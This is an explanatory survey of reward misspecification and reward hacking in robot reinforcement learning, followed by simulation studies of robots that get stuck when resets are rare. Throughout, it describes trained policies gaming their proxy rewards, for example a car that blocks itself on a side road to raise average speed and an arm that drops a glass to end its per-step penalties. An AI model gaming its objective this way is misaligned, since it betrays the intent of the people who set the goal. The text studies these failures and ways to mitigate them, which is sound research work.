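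Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. But a proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives equal scores to some plans that the owner values differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

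This holds only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If it can also act at random, cleaning only the attic on half of all days earns an average of 0.5 a day under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the attic plan higher even though the kitchen plan is better.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any randomized policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The argument is easiest to follow for a robot that tosses a weighted coin at the start of an episode to decide whether to follow the best policy or the worst one throughout. As the chance of using the best policy rises from 0 to 1, the true and proxy returns both rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum.

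Suppose another policy has the same true return as a coin with a 60% chance of the best policy, but the same proxy return as a coin with a 40% chance. A coin with a 50% chance then has a lower true return than this policy but a higher proxy return, so the rewards are hackable. This can be avoided only if the two percentages match for every policy, and then both rewards rank the policies identically.

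The full theorem also covers robots that cannot toss such a coin. It applies even if the robot uses only policies that are nearly the best possible under the proxy, or only policies that almost always take the same action in the same state, as a robot with a little exploration noise does. The result does not extend to a finite list of policies. If an engineer must choose among ten finished controllers that behave differently, there is always some proxy that departs from the true ranking without reversing any part of it.

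The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists somewhere, but training may never come near it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. Under it, a proxy is hackable even if the only reversal involves brilliant behaviour that scores badly under the proxy. They note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem still rules out a general recipe for a simplified reward that stays safe under any amount of optimisation.

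### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Hackability covers every kind of faulty proxy without distinguishing between them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the faults into three types. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* error, it measures a different quantity from the intended one. In a *scope* error, it measures the right quantity in only some of the places or times that matter. The paper's examples come from traffic control, but all three faults can also occur in the reward for a robot arm handling a glass.

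| Error | Robot arm carrying a glass | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | A spill costs less than a one-second delay | The reward counts commuting time and acceleration, but too little of the acceleration |
| Wrong concept | The reward measures the height of the gripper instead of the position of the glass | Average speed stands in for commuting time |
| Wrong scope | Sensors count collisions of the gripper but not of the elbow | The city measures speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets |

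Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies on each proxy, mostly varying the size of the neural network, and measured the true reward separately. For five of the nine proxies, more capable policies earned less true reward. This happened with one of the four proxies that had wrong weights, three of the four that had wrong concepts, and the only one that had the wrong scope. There are too few cases to rank the three types of error, but the results suggest that many faulty proxies are harmless in practice, as one would expect from Skalse and colleagues' caveat.

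The clearest failure involves a self-driving car merging onto a highway from a side road. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Policies with small networks merge the car, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks learn to stop the car on the side road permanently. The many cars on the highway then drive faster, which raises the average speed, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

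In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. An engineer who tests a reward with a small network may therefore see nothing wrong. In the traffic task, letting the cars set their acceleration more precisely also lowered the true return, while the proxy return stayed about the same.

The insulin task also shows that the "true" objective depends on whose viewpoint the designer takes. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who struggles to pay, so they made treatment cost the true objective and health risk the faulty proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same kind of simulator with health as the true objective and the cost of insulin as the proxy.

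### Proxies that fit ordinary behaviour

The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, but hacking still occurred. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the correlation to the ordinary behaviour that designers usually have in mind when they write a reward. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever park on a slip road indefinitely, so their behaviour provides almost no evidence about whether average speed is still a good proxy when a car does that.

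Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a definition. They choose a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and call R̃ an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with R is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy, not merely a mediocre one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition, which is less strict than the one from 2022, and includes a proof that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable in this sense.

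The definition leads to a guarantee. Let g be the gain in proxy return over the base policy, and measure all gains in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from that of the base policy. It is 0 if the two are identical. It is 2 if the new policy spends all its time on behaviour that took up a third of the base policy's time, in the same proportions, and 4 if that behaviour took up a fifth. If r is 0.8 and the proxy return rises by one standard deviation, the true return must rise by at least 0.19 when χ² = 2. When χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen.

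Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ², which discourages the policy from straying. They compare occupancy measures because comparing single actions can miss the problem. In the insulin task, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin at each step leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true return over five training runs; numbers closer to zero are better.

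| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on √χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty removed the damage in all three tasks, but Laidlaw and colleagues picked its strength by looking at the true return. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody can do this when the true reward is unknown. They train the policy against the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. In the same units, this gives the bound

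true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The new bound barely changes the two examples above, from 0.19 to 0.20 and from −0.25 to −0.24. It makes more difference when the policy has moved no further than the gain in proxy return required. With χ² = 1, for example, the bound rises from 0.50 to 0.80. In simulation, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than those of the earlier method. Their method still needs a value for r, and they know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values for each task and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

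Both bounds apply only if the new policy stays within the states the base policy visits and the actions it takes in them. Outside that range, the true reward can be arbitrarily bad without changing the correlation. This is a problem for a robot whose worst outcomes are irreversible. If the base policy comes from a careful person who never drops a glass, the data contain no drops, so we can't tell from a high correlation how the proxy scores a drop. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained by the earlier method sometimes entered states the base policy never visits, because the network that estimates χ² had received too little training to detect them.

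### The weight of a distant penalty

A designer who knows about a hazard can account for it with a penalty or a constraint. A penalty is a negative number that the training software adds to the reward when the bad event happens. A constraint is a limit on a quantity measured separately from the reward.

Penalties are simple, but discounting shrinks them just as it shrinks distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 points for breaking the glass 300 steps ahead has a present weight of only

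100 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9.

A speed bonus of 0.052 points per step, collected over the same 300 steps, has a discounted value of about 4.94. A policy that collects the bonus and then is certain to break the glass therefore scores slightly higher than one that does neither, even though the undiscounted penalty is about 2,000 times the bonus for a single step.

The penalty's weight also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety. At 50 commands a second, 300 steps last six seconds. If the engineers slow the robot to ten commands a second and keep the discount factor, the same six seconds take 60 steps and the penalty weighs about 55. If they keep 50 commands a second and raise the discount factor to 0.999, it weighs about 74.

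Even without discounting, a penalty lowers the expected return of a risky action but doesn't rule it out. If a reckless movement has a 1% chance of breaking the glass, the penalty of 100 lowers its expected return by 1 point, so any shortcut that gains more than 1 point is still worth the risk.

### Limits on expected cost

A constraint lets the designer state a tolerable level of harm instead of a price. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual framework, the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function c, which might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget α. The task is to find the policy that solves

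maximise J(π, R̃) subject to J(π, c) ≤ α,

where J(π, c) is the expected discounted cost of an episode.

Many algorithms solve this by way of the *Lagrangian*, which combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π, R̃) − λ × (J(π, c) − α).

The multiplier λ is never negative. Training alternates between changing the policy to increase L and changing λ to decrease it. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode, λ is 5 and the current policy averages 0.3 collisions, ignoring the discount. The policy exceeds the limit by 0.2, so L is 1 point lower than the return. The algorithm then raises λ in proportion to the excess, perhaps to 7, which increases the penalty for each collision in the next round. Once the policy is under the limit, λ falls. In effect, λ is a penalty per collision that the algorithm adjusts until the policy meets the limit, so the designer does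 not have to guess it.

The limit applies to an average, however, so it permits rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 1 per episode, a light touch counts as 1 and a blow that breaks the shelf counts as 100. A policy that lightly touches the shelf once in every episode meets the limit exactly, as does one that avoids the shelf in 99 episodes out of 100 and breaks it in the other.

A cost function that only counts collisions also treats brushing a cushion and striking a hand as equal harms. A finer scale would separate them, but someone would have to decide how many cush(contacts) equal one struck hand, which is the kind of judgement that made penalties hard to set. Discounting also shrinks the cost of later collisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, two certain collisions at step 300 have a combined discounted cost of about 0.098, which fits within a budget of 0.1.

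A constraint on the final policy also does not limit what happens during training. The Lagrangian method raises λ only after the policy has exceeded its limit, so it needs violations to find the right value. If the collision rate falls linearly from 1 per episode to 0.01 over 10,000 episodes, the final policy may be well within its limit, but the robot will have had about 5,000 collisions. These are harmless in simulation, but on hardware most of the harm is done before the policy meets its limit.

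In principle, a budget of zero forbids every action with a nonzero cost. Anwar and colleagues assume such hard limits in their theory but use a very small positive budget in their experiments, because their learned cost function never outputs exactly zero and no policy could meet a strict limit. Random exploration raises a related difficulty, because noise that can produce any command has some chance of producing a forbidden one.

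Many constraints are also hard to express mathematically. Anwar and colleagues propose learning them from demonstrations, and illustrate the idea with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal. The reward favours the lower bridge because that route is shorter, but in the real world a lion is standing on it, and the simulator contains no lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. Because the expert chose the longer route, the algorithm infers that something must be wrong with the lower bridge. It can learn only about dangers that the expert takes a detour to avoid in the demonstrations.

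Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying limits and weights. This is a little harsh, since a tolerable collision rate is easier to discuss than a penalty per collision. But adding a constraint cannot fix a faulty reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, notes that a policy can satisfy all its safety constraints and still hack its reward. The arm that lets go of the glass at the first step, because it loses a point for every further step, never collides with anything. It therefore meets any limit on collisions, and a safety filter that checks only for collisions would also let it open its gripper.

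### When crashing is the cheap way out

That arm illustrates a general problem with negative rewards per step. A failure that ends the episode also stops the losses. Letting go scores −1 and the careful carry −200, so the penalty for dropping the glass must exceed 199 points for the careful carry to score higher.

The necessary penalty also depends on how skilled the robot is. Early in training, a clumsy policy might need 1,000 steps to reach the shelf, which would score −900 even if nothing went wrong. The drop penalty would then have to exceed 899 points. A penalty that is large enough for a competent robot can thus teach a beginner to give up by breaking the glass. (Positive rewards per step have the opposite fault, because they pay the robot to put off finishing.)

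### An audit of driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited published reward functions to find out how common such errors are. They collected 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, and some from respected autonomous-vehicle venues. They arbitrarily chose ten to study closely, wrote to the papers' authors for missing details, and then developed eight sanity checks.

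| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, such as staying in the lane centre, instead of for outcomes | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 testable functions |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than parking despite too many crashes | All 9 testable functions |
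| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case, no catastrophic ones |
| Missing attribute | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | A warning sign, no count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | A warning sign, no count |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until the trained policy looked good | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
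| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task definition | 9 of 10 papers studied closely |

For the check on preference order, Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car over a certain crash, but seven of the nine functions give the crash a higher score. (The tenth function belongs to a task in which collisions appear impossible.)

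One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward adds 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of extra speed. It subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 points for moving fully into the other lane. Knox and colleagues assume a one-kilometre route and a speed of 60 km/h at the crash:

500 + (0.05 × 60) − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501.

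The parked car scores 0. With these weights, wrecking the car lowers the score by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The damage weight would have to be about 25 million times as large for the parked car to score higher than the wrecked one.

Knox and colleagues add up rewards without a discount because they regard discounting as an aid to learning, not as part of the task. Discounting does not fix this function. At a steady 60 km/h, with ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the crash still scores about 160 and the parked car 0. Discounting can also introduce errors. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list it as a source of misalignment, along with shaping and trial-and-error design.

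Another of the seven, from a 2020 paper on planning in CARLA, shows how penalties add up over time. Each second, a parked car loses about 16.7 points for falling short of its target speed and 1 point for covering no distance, and gains 7.5 for keeping clear of obstacles. Over the 360-second time limit, including a 50-point penalty for running out of time, its score comes to −3,711. The trip that ends in a crash scores about 175. A crash also loses 50 points, so a car that hit something at the start would score around −50, far higher than one that stayed parked.

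### The collision rate a reward permits

The two functions that rank the parked car above the crash could still permit very dangerous driving. To test this, Knox and colleagues add a third trip that reaches the destination safely. They look for the success rate p at which a mixture of successful and crashed trips scores the same as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

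where G is the total reward for a trip. Any success rate above p makes driving score higher than parking. There are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crashed one, and a crashed trip covers half the route, so the distance per collision at this point is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

One of the two functions comes from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 points per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the far side. A successful turn takes about 20 steps and scores 0.8, a crash scores −10.1 and waiting out the time limit scores −1. This gives

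p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835,

or about five successes per crash. The route is only 20 metres long, so driving scores higher than waiting unless the car crashes more often than once every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine functions sets the limit at about one kilometre per collision. A policy at that limit would crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, based on a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues of how far those drivers travel between collisions reported to the police.

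Some engineers would reply that low collision penalties are deliberate. If the penalty is very large, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it does better by never moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The low penalty would then be a temporary training aid rather than part of the goal. To find the proper value, they suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would cost $11.60. This would put fuel, delay and danger on the same scale, although passenger experience and obedience to the law remain hard to value in money.

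### What the scores leave open

The audit shows how nine reward functions rank certain trips, but it does not show that any car learned to crash. All seven functions that score the crash above the parked car come from work in simulators or a racing video game, where a collision damages nothing, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the game. All seven also give the highest score to the successful trip, so a policy that can drive safely would score lower by crashing.

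The flaw matters when safe arrival is uncertain, as it is for a beginner or any car in heavy fog. A real driver might then decide not to set out, but these functions reward setting out even if a crash halfway is certain. The CARLA reward also barely depends on how a trip ends. Under the same assumptions, a crash one metre before the destination scores about 1,000 and a safe arrival scores 1,003.

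The audited papers are all academic publications from 2020 or earlier, and the ten studied closely were not chosen at random. The audit therefore cannot establish how companies reward the cars they put on the road. Passing one check is also weak evidence that a reward function will pass another. The intersection reward, for example, ranks a parked car above one that is certain to crash, but still permits a collision every 110 metres.

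### Tuning the reward until the robot looks right

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues wrote their reward as a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched what it did, and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied. This process may explain why the audit found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles and change the reward. But it removes only the faults that show up during tuning.

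*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) directly studied how experts design rewards. The most faithful reward is often 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but an untrained agent almost never succeeds, so this reward gives it almost no information. Experts therefore replace it with a denser reward, found by trial and error, that gives feedback along the way.

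Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that such a reward can be *overfit* to the learning algorithm and its settings, meaning that it works well with those the designer used for tuning but worse with others. They also found overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. Changing a robot's learning algorithm or training it for longer can therefore expose a fault in a reward that used to work. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers routinely use short training runs while tuning a reward and a long one at the end.

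Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically set rewards by judging how good each action is in each state, taking each pair separately. But the algorithm maximises the sum over the whole episode. Suppose an expert gives the arm 2 points for every step in which it holds the glass and 10 for setting it on the shelf, which ends the episode. These values seem sensible because finishing is better than holding. If the arm holds the glass for 99 steps and then sets it down, it earns 208 points, but if it keeps holding the glass until the episode ends at step 300, it earns 600.

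## Simulation experiments on robots that get stuck

If a simulated arm knocks a glass under a cupboard at step 10 of a 300-step episode, it loses only the remaining 290 steps of practice, because the simulator resets the scene for the next episode. A physical robot would lose every step until somebody fetched the glass. Several research groups have removed these automatic resets from their simulators, or made them rare, to test how well robots learn when they can get stuck.

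### Free resets after every episode

Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a graphics processor runs many copies of a scene side by side and each copy returns to a starting state after a fixed number of steps, or sooner if the robot fails. According to Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, the usual interval is 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds to a few minutes of robot time.

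Engineers also use resets to make learning easier. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, start some episodes with the simulated gripper at one of 1,000 workable grasp points on an object, and others with a part already halfway into its hole. The robot can then practise the end of a task before it has learned the beginning. If it enters an unsafe or physically impossible state, it receives a penalty and the episode ends. The finished policies worked on a real arm without further training and often retried after a failure, but this training gives the robot no experience of being stuck for long.

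Sharma and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train a simulated cheetah to run and a simulated fish to swim to a target, and varied the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Both learned much less at the longer intervals. A small change to the way the algorithm estimates future reward fixed the problem for the cheetah but did not help the fish. Once the fish reaches the target, it must swim away before it can practise again, and nothing in its reward encourages that. Rare resets can therefore hold back learning even when there is no unrecoverable state.

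### A reset policy with a veto

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, proposed that a robot should learn to undo its task while it learns to do it. They train two policies that share the same body. The task policy earns the ordinary reward, and the reset policy earns a reward for bringing the robot and scene back to a starting state. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
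2. The software checks the reset policy's estimated return for that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot doesn't carry out the action, and the reset policy takes over at once. This is an *early abort*.
3. Otherwise the robot acts, and the task policy learns from the result.
4. When the attempt ends, the reset policy tries to restore a starting state and learns from its own reward.
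5. If a chosen number of reset attempts in a row fail, the robot calls for a manual reset.

In the simplest case, the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is the probability that the robot can get back. The larger experiments used a graded reward of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, so the highest possible discounted total was 100. The usual threshold was 10. If the reward were 0 until the robot got back and 1 from then on, a robot that was certain to get back but took about 230 steps would score 10. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the robot is unlikely to get back or that it would take a long time.

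The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the robot most needs them. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks and aborted if any estimate fell below the threshold. With only one network, a simulated arm failed to learn a puck-pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

The results were encouraging at the time. The arm could knock the puck out of its own reach, but it eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a 14-metre cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward because it spent less time at the bottom. In a small grid of squares, a stricter threshold cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training. Allowing the arm four reset attempts instead of one before a manual reset reduced manual resets by a factor of 2.5, but it also lowered the reward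 by up to a quarter.

The reset policy also helped where nothing could go permanently wrong. In one task, a robot had to swing a ball into a cup. Without a reset policy, it held the ball in the cup after the first catch because that earned the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch reliably. The reset policy tipped the ball out so the robot could try again.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged the method's limits. Like a safety critic, the reset policy needs examples of a danger before it can predict it. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. All the experiments took place in simulation, where software can check exactly whether the scene is back to its starting state. The engineers also wrote the reset rewards by hand, for example as the distance from the puck to its starting point, so the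 reset policy also has a proxy reward that could be wrong.

### Learning when to call for help

A robot trained this way calls for help when its reset policy keeps failing. If the robot is truly stuck, the repeated attempts waste time, and if the reset policy is merely unskilled, the call wastes a person's time. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, instead trained a network to recognise unrecoverable states, using yes-or-no labels for whether the robot could still recover from a given state.

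Labelling every state individually would take a supervisor far too long. But once a robot enters an unrecoverable state, all later states are unrecoverable too, so the supervisor only needs to find the first one. Suppose a robot runs for 25,000 steps and pushes a mug over the edge at step 18,000. The supervisor checks step 12,500 and finds it recoverable, so all earlier states are recoverable too. Step 18,750 is unrecoverable, so all later states are as well. The supervisor keeps halving the remaining range and can label all 25,000 states with about 15 checks.

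The network learns from these labels to estimate the probability that a state is recoverable. When the estimate drops below 0.5, the robot takes random actions for a few hundred steps to collect more examples, then requests a reset. On a physical robot, these random movements could turn a harmless jam, such as an elbow caught behind a shelf, into damage. Training also treats an unrecoverable state as if it forever earned a constant reward lower than any ordinary reward, so the policy learns to avoid such states.

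| Simulated task | How the robot gets stuck | Resets requested | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a target | Drops the mug beyond a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Insert a peg into a box | Knocks the peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Run at a given speed (cheetah) | Flips onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

Xie and colleagues report needing up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods on object-handling tasks. In the mug and peg tasks, the robot asked for help about once in 25,000 steps. At 50 commands a second, that would average one call about every eight minutes, although calls became less frequent as training went on. A low count does not by itself show that a method works. One earlier method with no rule for calling help used only ten resets but made no meaningful progress on the tasks.

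The simulator supplied exact labels. At ten seconds per label, a person would need almost six hours to label the peg task. Fewer labels may be enough, since in a simple maze, a variant that requested them only when the network was unsure needed fewer than 100 instead of about 3,000. Human labels would also contain mistakes. When Xie and colleagues gave each trench state in the same maze a 20% chance of being wrongly labelled "recoverable", the robot succeeded only about 60% of the time, even with a majority vote over neighbouring states.

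A more basic weakness is that the network recognises only dead ends that resemble earlier ones. If a robot first gets stuck late in training, the network may classify the new state as recoverable, which delays the call for help. Xie and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot.

### CRONOS: large pretrained models with rare resets

These experiments trained small networks from scratch. A vision-language-action model starts with far more knowledge, because its developers have already trained it on many human demonstrations, so it might be expected to get stuck less often. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two such models, OpenVLA (about seven billion parameters) and SpatialVLA (about four billion).

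CRONOS is a set of 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks in four scenes. Each scene has two objects and two receptacles, which makes four instructions of the form "put the object on the receptacle". The robot has 80 steps for each task. Ordinary training resets the scene after every task. With a reset every 320 steps, the robot does four tasks in a row in the same scene, and with a reset every 2,560 steps it does 32. Between resets, anything it knocks over in one task is still lying there in the next. Wu and colleagues then tested all the policies in tidy scenes on one task at a time.

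| Steps between scene resets | Tasks between resets | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 4 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 32 | 0% | 2% |

Pretraining did not protect either model. Wu and colleagues tracked SpatialVLA's success rate during training and found that it peaked just after each reset and then declined. Snapshots of the scene show that it declined because the robot nudged objects a little further apart with every task, until some were out of reach or fell off the table. Any task involving those objects was then impossible, so the robot received zero reward whatever it did.

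An unrecoverable state therefore does more damage than one lost attempt. The training algorithm makes actions more likely when their results are better than expected and less likely when they are worse. If every action leads to zero reward, the algorithm has no differences to learn from, so the data the robot keeps collecting cannot improve the policy.

A clumsy policy also reaches this point sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each task has a 5% chance of leaving the scene unrecoverable. If the scene is reset after every four tasks, 93% of tasks begin in a usable scene, but if it is reset after every 32, only about 50% do. For a policy early in training with a 20% chance per task, those figures fall to 74% and 16%. Such a policy gets the least usable practice when it needs the most, so it may never become competent enough to keep the scene usable.

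### Which resets helped

Part of the decline came from the arm's starting pose rather than from lost objects. Both models were trained on demonstrations in which the arm usually starts in the same pose, but in continuous training it starts each task wherever the last one ended. Wu and colleagues had the arm return to its standard pose between tasks, which needs no human help. This raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every 320 steps and by 10 points when it was reset every 2,560. They kept this change in later experiments, where training with a reset every 2,560 steps reached 14% success.

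Frequent resets early in training helped further, as one would expect if getting stuck does the most harm then. Wu and colleagues reset the scene every 320 steps for the first 600,000 steps and every 2,560 steps after that, and success rose from 14% to 40%. The early phase needs about 1,875 resets instead of 234, so the improvement still requires a lot of labour.

The largest gain came from resetting a scene when it became unrecoverable. Between tasks, a short program checked whether any object had fallen off the table or lay outside the robot's reach, and forced a reset if one had. Success rose from 14% to 64%, almost the level SpatialVLA had reached with a reset after every task. To test whether the gain came simply from more resets, Wu and colleagues also compared the methods with a budget of 1,000 resets each, and forced resets still did best.

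The program reads the exact position of every object from the simulator. A physical robot would have to judge from camera images whether a glass is within reach, a problem Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

They also tried a learned reset based on *Leave no Trace*, in which the model alternated between a normal task and an instruction to put the object back on the table. This method did no better than periodic resets alone. A version that also practised moving the object to random places failed to learn any of the tasks.

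### Why the learned reset disappointed

Wu and colleagues give two reasons. Putting an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, so the robot has to learn two skills with the same amount of practice. The robot can also knock an object out of reach while practising the reset, and the reset policy then can't retrieve it.

The comparison with the earlier method is not quite fair, however. Wu and colleagues describe a model that alternates between task and reset, but not an early abort. In *Leave no Trace*, the abort stops the robot from entering an unrecoverable state, and lowering its threshold increased the number of manual resets. The original robot could also call for help after failed resets, while the learned-reset robot in CRONOS had to wait for the next scheduled reset. CRONOS therefore shows that practising resets is not enough, but not that a reset policy is useless as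 a warning system.

The tasks also differ. The arm with the puck had one object and one goal, and it received the exact position of everything. The models in CRONOS work from images, and a mistake with one object can ruin several tasks.

In 2021, Sharma and colleagues had already found reasons to doubt learned resets when they compared them with frequent resets done for the robot. A learned reset policy scored a perfect 1.00 at closing a door and 0.94 at moving a mug, but 0 at inserting a peg, where training with resets done for the robot scored 1.00. Eysenbach and colleagues had earlier solved a peg task, but their robot started with the peg in the hole and practised putting it back from gradually greater distances. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the peg started on the table.

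A robot can learn its reset from human demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, used demonstrations to train a small real arm to put a cube in a tray and to take it out again. The retrieval policy, which resets the scene for the placing task, learned from 76 demonstrations, 25 of which began in states where the robot had failed. It succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts, but a person still had to step in when the arm knocked the cube out of reach.

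Learned resets remain common. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists them among the main ways to train robots without manual resets, along with sets of tasks that undo one another and planned sequences of starting states. Simulation results suggest pairing learned resets with a reliable test for whether the robot is stuck and a person who responds when it is. Recovery policies that take over before a robot gets stuck have also worked on physical robots.

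### Practice in untidy scenes

Rare resets had one benefit. Wu and colleagues trained both models for 2.9 million steps, with a reset after every task or every four tasks. They then tested the policies in scenes unlike the tidy layouts at the start of training. In the "overlap" scenes, at least two objects lay within 12 centimetres of each other. In the "cluttered" scenes, the simulator dropped the objects onto the table from random positions.

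| Model | Reset interval | Overlap | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80 steps | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| OpenVLA | 320 steps | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 80 steps | 55.2% | 51.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 320 steps | 64.3% | 55.0% |

The gains were modest, but the policies achieved them with a quarter as many resets. The difference was larger when the robot had to do four tasks in a row. Both training methods gave similar results on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time when trained with fewer resets and 26% when trained with more, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. By the fourth task, training with fewer resets had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's. A household robot would face similar conditions, since no one would reset the kitchen between tasks.

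Sharma and colleagues had found something similar. They tested policies for moving a mug from starting positions spread evenly over the table. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two trained with rare resets lost 14.3% and 2%.

The likely cause is the variety of starting positions, not the shortage of resets. Yin and colleagues get that variety by resetting the simulated robot more often, into thousands of different situations. On hardware, where a person can't set up thousands of scenes, the mess the robot makes may be the easiest source of variety, as long as it remains recoverable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a recovery system that restores only convenient states may exclude the failures a policy needs to learn from.

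### Costs that the simulator does not count

In all these simulations, getting stuck means that an object or the robot itself is in the wrong position, such as a mug beyond the boundary or a cheetah on its back. Nothing breaks, so the experiments measure how unrecoverable states affect learning but don't include irreversible damage.

Simulation experiments also count every reset as one, however much work it takes. Telrandhe and Sharma recorded how long resets took a person during 51 minutes of practice on their robot arm. When the robot asked for help, the reset took 8.8 seconds on average. One repair, after the arm had knocked a cube out of reach, took 130 seconds, about 60% of all the human time in the two sessions that used that rule for calling for help.

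If each reset took a person 8.8 seconds, the roughly 36,000 resets in 2.9 million steps of ordinary CRONOS training would take almost 89 hours. Resetting every 320 steps would reduce the total to about 22 hours. A real scene with several objects would probably take longer to restore than one cube. These figures also exclude the time the person would have to stay nearby between resets.

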